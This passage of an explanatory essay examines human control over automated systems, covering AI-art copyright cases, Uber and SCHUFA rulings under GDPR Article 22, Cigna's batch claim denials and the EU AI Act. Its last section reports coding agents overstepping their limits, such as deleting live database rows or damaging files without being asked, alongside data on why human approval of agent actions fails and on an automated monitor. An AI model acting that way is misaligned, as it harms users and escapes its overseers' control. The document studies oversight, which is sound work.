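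The owl pitchers show that a short prompt settles the subject and leaves nearly everything else open. That alone would not distinguish Allen from a street photographer, who decides very little of what is in the street. The bunny example weakens his case more, because the program ignored things the user had asked for. A human artist who was told to leave out the cake would leave it out. The Office's comparison therefore overstates the control a prompt gives, since a prompt could give less control than a letter to a competent painter.

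In other ways the comparison is unfair to Allen. Few painters would produce 2,500 attempts for one customer. If a collector isn't the author of a painting, the painter is, but if Allen isn't the author of the Midjourney image, no one is. The lithographers wanted the Supreme Court to reach the same conclusion about the portrait of Wilde.

### What the retries prove

Allen offered the 624 prompts as proof of his persistence and vision. The Office replied that effort does not earn a copyright, as the courts had held in *Mannion* and *Meshwerks*, and that someone who needs hundreds of tries to get an "acceptable" image probably isn't determining what comes out. It added that nothing suggested the first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the last one. At each stage, it said, Allen could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again.

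The Office makes a good point about accepting and rejecting, but overstates it. When Allen asked for variations on an image, the next four pictures resembled the one he had picked, so his choice shaped them. And even if Midjourney kept no information from one prompt to the next, Allen wrote the last prompt after seeing what hundreds of others had produced.

So the number of retries doesn't show whether Allen was learning to steer the model or only generating images until a good one turned up. If he was learning, his later images should have come closer to his aim than his earlier ones, and a change of wording should have had roughly the effect he expected. If he wasn't, the good images would have been scattered at random throughout. The prompts and grids, in order, could help show which it was, but Allen kept the prompts to himself.

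In a footnote, the Office also excluded from its argument models released from early 2025 onwards, which let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. If a user can ask for a smaller helmet and keep everything else the same, they are no longer choosing between whole images. The Office's most persuasive point against Allen may therefore not apply to a person doing the same job today.

The court had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law described the case as still open, and no decision seems to have been reported since. McBrayer had expected one by the end of September. The decision may settle less than both sides hope, because courts overturn an agency's findings of fact only if the evidence for them is very thin, and the judge could uphold the refusal on the ground that Allen would not limit his claim.

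### Conception and execution

Ginsburg and Budiardjo give a more exact way to describe what Allen did and didn't do. They divide authorship into conception, the detailed creative plan, and execution, the process of turning that plan into something concrete. Conception requires more than a general idea, and the plan has to guide the execution.

An author can leave the physical work to someone else. A sculptor can make a small model and have welders build it at full size, as Alexander Calder did with his large steel sculptures. Like a secretary taking dictation, the welders are not authors, because the sculptor has already decided how the work should look. But a helper who receives only a general idea and works out the plan herself may be the sole author.

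Ginsburg and Budiardjo treat machines in much the same way, except that a machine can't be an author because it has no creative plan of its own. They regard it as a faithful agent of its designers or its users, and ask which of them planned the result. Some machines produce a work at the push of a button, so any creativity came from the designer. Others combine the designer's contribution with the user's instructions. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that sometimes neither the designer nor the user will have been involved closely enough, and the result will be "authorless".

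Allen had more of a plan than the boy in *The Little Prince*, who only asked for a sheep. He wanted an opera in space helmets, with a stage and a window. But he did not tell the Copyright Office that he had specified the number of people, the look of each dress or the source of the light. A welder given a plan like this would have had to design the sculpture. Midjourney's engineers didn't plan those details either, since none of them had thought of an opera in space helmets. The details came from a model trained on other people's pictures, which started from random visual noise.

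This is hard to reconcile with Ginsburg and Budiardjo's 2019 claim that even the most sophisticated generative machines only carry out processes that humans designed. Midjourney's engineers designed its training, but nobody wrote the rules it uses to compose a stage. If Midjourney is a faithful agent, it is unclear whose wishes it is carrying out when it places a singer on that stage. By Ginsburg and Budiardjo's own test, most of the visual detail in Allen's image therefore probably has no author.

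Allen could fairly object to anyone who demanded a full plan before the first prompt, since few artists start with one. Painters find out what they want by seeing what they have done, and he may have done the same as the grids came in. But a painter who decides halfway through that a wall should be darker can darken it directly, whereas Allen had to send another description and wait. The French lawyer Thomas described the photographer as a stranger to what is taking place. That description fits Allen quite well during each run of Midjourney, though he could repeat a run far more easily than Sarony could repeat a sitting.

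Allen also replied that an artist may adopt an accident. He cited a 1951 appeal court opinion about mezzotint engravings of old paintings. The judge remarked that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist into making an unintended change, the copyist could adopt the change and own it. The Office answered that the copyist would be adopting a mark made by his own hand, which is different from approving someone else's work. Allen had conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

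The Office is right about the engraver, but photographs are harder to explain this way because light rather than a hand makes the marks. Benjamin Falk didn't ask the child in his photograph to put her finger in her mouth, but he saw the gesture and adopted it before he took the picture. Allen, by contrast, could approve a detail only after Midjourney had produced it.

### A machine as author, and a picture edited in pieces

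Unlike Allen, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author when he tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. An appeals court in Washington ruled against him on 18 March 2025 (Bomboy, 2025, *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*). The judges found that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and a machine has no lifespan.

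Thaler also tried to argue that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges would not consider this because he had given up the argument at an earlier stage. They also declined to say how much AI a human author may use. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in March 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) concludes that it now appears settled that AI cannot be the author, and that Allen's case may show to what extent a person who uses AI can be the author.

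The Copyright Office had concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It compared repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, which gives more results to choose from but no more control over any one of them. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* identifies this as the point Allen disputes, since he describes his prompts as deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. The Office contrasted prompting with the work of Jackson Pollock, who could not decide where each drop of paint would land but chose the colours and layers and moved his own arm.

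Under the report, people who do more than prompt can claim copyright in their own drawing if it is still recognisable in the output, in the changes they make afterwards, and in the way they select and arrange generated pieces. The Office had already applied this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney. Kashtanova had used hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Office registered the text and the way Kashtanova had combined it with the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

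The day after it published the report, the Office registered a single image on similar grounds. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, had generated a starting picture for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, then reworked it in about thirty-five steps. In each step he marked one area, had the program regenerate it, and chose a result. The Office refused him at first but changed its mind after he sent a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

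Keirsey had no more control than Allen over how the program drew any one piece, but he could keep a face he liked and replace what was next to it. Photographers who avoid handwork can't do this, and neither could Allen until he opened Photoshop. Keirsey could also prove what he had done, because the video showed the rejected versions as well as the finished picture.

### Courts in China

The Beijing Internet Court had gone further in November 2023. *Li v. Liu* concerned a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Liu, a blogger, had used it to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that identified its source. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, roughly $70.

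The judges credited Li with designing how the woman should look, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the program's parameters and picking the picture that met his expectations. They thought the people who built the model had made a tool and did not intend to create this picture. Like Allen, they used the camera as a precedent, reasoning that a photograph can still express the photographer's choices even though phones have made photography much easier.

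Some of the choices the court credited are weak evidence of control. Li used many stock phrases asking for high quality or excluding cartoons and bad anatomy, which would suit almost any realistic portrait. They resemble Abraham Zapruder's choice of colour film. Li also changed one thing at a time, which is better evidence because it lets a person see what each change does. He got a second picture by changing the strength of an add-on model, a third by changing the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), and a fourth by adding words about the woman's expression and pose. The owl pitchers vary because each started from different noise, but with the noise held fixed, the same prompt will normally give the same picture again.

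Later Chinese courts have asked for more proof. A court in Changshu protected an image of a half-heart floating on water after its maker showed how he had revised the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. But a court in nearby Zhangjiagang rejected a claim by a designer who could not reproduce his Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs or supply records of how he had made and changed them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself turned down a claimant whose only evidence was a simulation made afterwards, and told users that they must be able to document their prompts, choices and revisions.

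These courts do not bind one another, so their rulings don't amount to a settled Chinese rule. But they have moved from asking whether the user could have made creative choices to asking which ones he can prove. American courts rarely ask photographers for such proof. Allen might have had a good chance under *Li v. Liu*, but after the later rulings he would probably have had to reveal how he made the image.

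### How much a person can control by choosing

Allen's best claim to the Midjourney image is that he chose it. Photographers have often relied on choosing too. Sarony picked No. 18 from a couple of dozen portraits, and David Slater could only choose among the pictures a macaque had taken. How much control a person gains by choosing depends on how many candidates there are, how they differ and what the person is looking for.

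Suppose Allen's prompts had no effect at all and every image had the same small chance *p* of satisfying him. The chance of finding at least one good image among *n* is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If he cared about ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the window was round, and each came out right half the time independently of the others, about one image in a thousand would have all ten. With 2,496 images, he would have a 91 per cent chance of finding one. So he could get a picture that matched a fairly demanding idea without influencing Midjourney at all. If he cared about twenty features, his chance would fall to about one in 420, because each extra feature halves the number of images that qualify.

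Building on earlier choices greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Getting all twenty features right in one fresh image would take about a million attempts on average. But if each new set of four images kept everything already right, Allen could settle the features one at a time. At least one of the four would have the next feature right fifteen times out of sixteen, so he would need about 21 rounds, or 85 images, on average. Midjourney's variations preserved only a general likeness, so he could not have worked this efficiently, and the Office's account suggests that he used them only late in the process. Keirsey came much closer to working this way by replacing one area at a time.

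This arithmetic only works if the person knows what he is looking for. Someone who takes whichever image pleases him most will also end up with a good one, but the generator will have determined its subject. Giving the same person a fresh set of images could distinguish the two cases. If he again picks a round window and a singer on the left, his choice controls those features. If he is just as happy with a picture of a harbour, he has shown good taste, which can win a prize, but not control over the subject.

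Allen's lawyer told the Office that Allen had accepted the image because he found it aesthetically appealing and because it was similar to what he had intended. Both reasons are probably true. The first could apply to any beautiful picture, but the second implies that Allen would have rejected a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. The images he rejected, especially the good ones, would help show how specific his intention was.

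Choosing has another weakness, which matters more when the output has a practical use. A person can reject only the faults he notices, and can avoid a fault only if some candidate is free of it. An office manager might ask an AI agent for four summaries of a contract and send out the clearest. If all four omit the penalty clause and she hasn't read the contract, she will send out an incomplete summary whichever one she picks.

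## Drivers dismissed by software, and when a human reviewer counts in law

When an employee merely approves software's decisions about other people, the harm falls on those people rather than mainly on the company. European data protection law lets them challenge such decisions, and the company may then have to show what its employee contributed. Uber was in this position when four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts.

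### What Uber's software and staff did

Uber told each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages didn't say what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a write-up of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Without an account, none of the drivers could offer rides through Uber.

Uber described a two-step process. Software first checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and then two employees of the company's operational risk team investigated. Under internal protocols, they had to look at other facts as well as the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber also said that both employees had to agree before it closed an account. This procedure was fairly careful if the staff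 followed it.

Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' rights over their data, brought the case alongside two others. In the other two, six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, wanted their data and an explanation of how software treated them. Uber's software matched passengers with drivers and set fares. Ola's software calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver, and used both when allocating work.

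### Why it matters whether a person took part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when the law allows it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

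Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies have a reason to employ someone just to click "approve". European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they last revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under these guidelines human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

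Suppose software flags a driver for a long detour. The reviewer needs the authority to clear the driver, enough knowledge to recognise an innocent explanation such as a closed road, and access to something that could reveal the closure, such as the driver's own account. They also have to look at it, which takes time, so a heavy workload can make their authority, knowledge and access useless. The London studio owners who stayed away from the cricket ground had authority over their photographer, but they couldn't see what he needed to correct.

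### Two courts and one description

The 2021 case against Uber in the Amsterdam District Court was mostly about whether its decisions to dismiss drivers were "solely" automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court accepted Uber's explanation of its specialised team, its protocols and its rule of unanimity, and on that basis found that people had meaningfully intervened. The American courts had accepted Napoleon Sarony's description of his work in much the same way.

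On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the evidence for the same explanation. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), Uber had not made clear how its employees influenced the decisions, what qualifications they had or how much they knew. The court saw no evidence that the team, which worked in Krakow, had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures to show that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on the conversation.

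The judges concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's finding about the "humans in the loop".

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview can produce information that the software never had. It is weaker evidence that anybody weighed the answers, since a company could interview every driver it had already decided to dismiss. The missing figures would have helped here too, because they could have shown whether Uber had ever kept an account open because of an interview.

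The court found that Uber had failed to show that the team in Krakow did more than approve every alert, not that the team did nothing more. So we learn more from the ruling about the records a company should keep than about what happened in Krakow. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

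The drivers also won most of their requests for an explanation. Uber and Ola had argued that explaining their systems would give away trade secrets and help fraudsters evade them. The court thought withholding everything was disproportionate. It required the companies to disclose which factors had counted and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions.

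However, the court gave this right to an explanation only to people subject to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a similar request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, drivers may also need the explanation to find out whether the reviewer did anything, even though they are entitled to it only if the reviewer did nothing. The three drivers overcame this problem because the court expected Uber to produce the evidence.

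### The fine of 2026

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that no human had taken part in the decisions, whereas the question in the Krakow case was whether the people who took part had contributed enough. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, this finding covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

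Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

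The figure of 126 excludes drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, including those whom the software flagged for apparently taking deliberate detours. Uber says a person reviewed such cases before it closed an account permanently, but by then the driver had already stopped earning. A reviewer who restores the account a week later ends the suspension but does not replace the lost earnings.

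A reviewer's role in pay decisions is harder to define. WIE International has brought a Dutch class action claiming that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. The Court of Appeal had already accepted in 2023 that pricing affects drivers considerably, because the system applies to every passenger they carry. Nobody could sensibly approve each fare by hand. People could set the pricing rules, check their effects and hear complaints, but this may not be enough, because Article 22 is about individual decisions.

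The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22. By March 2026, a draft circulating among the member states' governments had dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group that opposed the change.

### A score that other people follow

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. They belonged to different companies in a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After being refused a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

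The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the judges reasoned, people would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would have said that it decided nothing and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA produced the score. This division between SCHUFA and the bank resembles the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described between programmers who understand a weapon and commanders who answer for it.

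A bank clerk may have the authority to ignore a score and still not count as the person who decides, if in practice she always follows it. That seems right, but it is hard to judge how strongly a clerk relies on a score. Suppose two clerks both follow the score in 98 cases out of 100. One reads every file and finds that the score is usually sensible, while the other reads nothing and departs from it twice by mistake. Only the first is exercising judgement. To tell them apart, somebody would have to look at the two exceptions, or at what the clerks do when a score is plainly wrong.

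### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

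The Act writes into law what the EU's regulators had said in guidelines. But British companies that fail the test now face a milder rule. They may generally make significant decisions by software alone, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data, such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A driver in the position of the three who won in Amsterdam could therefore insist that a person look at the case, but would find it harder to argue that Uber should never have left the decision to software. Worker Info Exchange had complained in 2023 that an earlier bill would strip workers of the protections they had just used in court.

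Whether human involvement was "meaningful" is still hard to establish. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision. That is probably too pessimistic, since the Amsterdam judges dealt with the problem by expecting the company to explain itself. But an outsider still needs evidence to check the explanation against, and the time spent on each case is relatively easy to measure.

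### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the reporters Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to flag claims for procedures it did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Its doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. The reporters found that over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

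That comes to about a hundred hours of work, compared with 25,000 if the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim. The doctors presumably had the authority to approve a claim and the training to judge one, so they met the first two of the regulators' criteria. But even a very good doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures by checking codes against its published policies, and that the system did not use AI. It also said the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. A patient could still get a bill for a test that the insurer should have covered.

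Cigna's explanation suggests that a doctor might have exercised judgement before the claims arrived, much as a photographer arranges a scene before the exposure. Somebody had to decide which diagnoses justified which tests, and a doctor can draw up such a list carefully. But this makes the later signatures harder to defend. If the list decided everything, the doctors who signed added only their names, and a patient with an unusual reason for a test needed one of them to read the file.

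Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, without deciding what the doctors had actually done. A central issue was the wording of health plans under which a medical director was to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The policyholders relied on this promise in their insurance plans, whereas the Uber drivers could rely on a general right against solely automated decisions.

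### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 applies to a decision about a particular person, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare for oversight before they use a system. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, detect when it malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

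They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber's two employees would have appeared to satisfy a rule like that, which is a reason to ask what each person checks as well as how many there are.

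A provider can include all these features and still leave an overseer with little control. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* gives the examples of an explanation that assumes knowledge the overseer lacks, an override that requires permission from somebody more senior, and a stop button that leaves the system in an unsafe state. It recommends testing explanations with the people who will do the overseeing. It also explains that Article 26 makes the company using the system responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and for supporting them.

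These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

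*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues from the SCHUFA judgment that a company that follows Article 14 of the AI Act may still break Article 22 of the GDPR, since even a well-equipped overseer may do little except follow the machine. The AI Act also leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it may not cover a fraud filter or a claims checker built entirely from fixed rules. But Article 22 may still apply to them, because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not anyone calls it AI.

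### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green, examined 41 policies of this kind. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human input. Green argued that nearly all of them mistakenly assumed that a person could judge the quality of the advice and correct it when it was wrong.

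According to Green, experiments showed that people followed bad algorithmic advice and overrode good advice, and that explanations of how an algorithm worked did not reliably help them tell the difference. Requiring human oversight could therefore make matters worse. An agency could introduce a flawed algorithm, reassure the public that an official would check it, and then blame the official for missing the error when the algorithm harmed someone. Telling overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, as the AI Act's wording suggests doing, would not cure the bias.

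Green wanted to move the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight would work. The public could then review and approve the plan. Under this approach, Uber would have had to test its risk team's reviews before relying on them, rather than describe them to a judge after dismissing the drivers.

Supporters of human review can reply that many of the experiments in Green's evidence asked people to improve on an algorithm's prediction using much the same information. A reviewer who phones a driver and learns that the road was closed doesn't have to be better at statistics than the software. Being heard may also matter to someone who loses their livelihood, even if the interview rarely changes the result. But this second point is about fairness to the driver and doesn't show that the reviewer controls the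 decision.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to affect the outcome, knows enough about the system and the situation, is in a fit state to act, and has intentions suited to the role. Most legal lists of requirements omit the last two conditions. A reviewer who is exhausted, or whose manager rewards them for closing cases, may have all the authority and training the law requires and still approve everything.

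Later research mostly supports Green's worry but narrows it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But when people were better than the AI, adding its help tended to improve the result. A 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy recommendations on hiring and lending. They were about as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

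A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on routine cases might still be worth having if they catch a rare and serious mistake, so the average across experiments isn't enough to decide whether a company should have one. To find out, the company would have to give reviewers some cases in which it already knows the software is wrong, with their usual workload and information, and count how many they catch.

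## Approving the actions of coding agents

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people using Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Each person received harmless requests for approval and one that was plainly dangerous, which most people approved. In August 2026 the company began replacing approval requests with an automated check. Programmers can also control an agent by approving its plans, interrupting its work or reviewing the finished code, and they seem to use their judgement more at some of these points than at others.

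### From the task to the finished change

Suppose a programmer who maintains an online shop finds that it charges some customers tax twice. She describes the fault to Claude Code and asks for a plan. Claude reads the relevant files and proposes to move the tax calculation into one place and add a test for it. She can accept this plan, change it or send it back. Claude then edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default required Claude to ask the user before every command and file change. She can interrupt at any time, for instance if she sees Claude rewriting the checkout page. When Claude finishes, she can test and read the changed files. In a company, she would usually submit them as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is added to the shared code.

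Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a person typically gave Claude about four instructions per session. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The researchers also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify each by who made it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

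This is close to the division between conception and execution that Ginsburg and Budiardjo use for authorship. Permission prompts may be hard to answer well because they are about execution, which the programmer has mostly handed over. She knows she wants customers to pay tax once, but she may have no opinion on Claude's next command.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits on it and working out the plan with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

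### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks the high approval rate for prompts suggests that many people approve them by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't settle this from the approval rate alone, just as we couldn't tell the two clerks apart by how often they followed the credit score. The more careful programmer may even approve more requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a programmer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, while a colleague who doesn't read the requests might approve 97% because he sometimes stops Claude for unrelated reasons.

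The two rates are also hard to compare. People have many good reasons to send back a harmless plan, such as preferring a simpler design, while a command that serves an agreed plan usually needs rejecting only if it is risky or mistaken. Someone who paid equal attention to both would therefore still reject more plans. But people's judgement does have an effect at this stage, since 39% of plans did not go ahead as Claude first proposed them.

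People also have more information when they judge a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show their users. Plans and side-by-side views of old and new text give the most information, while the most common kind of prompt shows only a one-line command. A programmer who sees a request to run a setup script learns the script's name but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often an approval goes wrong.

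Many programmers say they don't read every permission request carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

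Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. If people silence the most routine prompts first, the remaining ones should deserve more attention than average, which makes such a high approval rate somewhat more worrying.

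### One dangerous request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

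Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed the commands that the check let through, they would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

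Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. Fading attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, probably explains part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

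The testers had little reason to protect the code, since it was not theirs. A programmer who could wipe out her own company's customer records might read more carefully. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the organisers had chosen commands meant to be obviously dangerous. It's hard to say which effect was stronger. Even if people were three times as good at spotting danger in their own projects, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

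Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check rejected in this experiment. This matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught every dangerous command. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff, so it probably didn't get its high score by blocking nearly everything.

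People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

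The assistant in this experiment overstepped in more than a third of its requests, so people had good reason to keep reading. Each request also explained in plain language what would happen and who or what it would affect. A programmer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of cryptic but harmless ones has neither that incentive nor that explanation. Users might also welcome some of Yan's unrequested actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and it would be harsh to call that a failure of oversight.

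Yan also tested whether people did better when they decided in advance. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design.

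### The move to an automated check

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. This model blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then tries to find a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

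Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm Claude had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

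This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work. It also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the order found in flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so the figures support its case but do not prove it.

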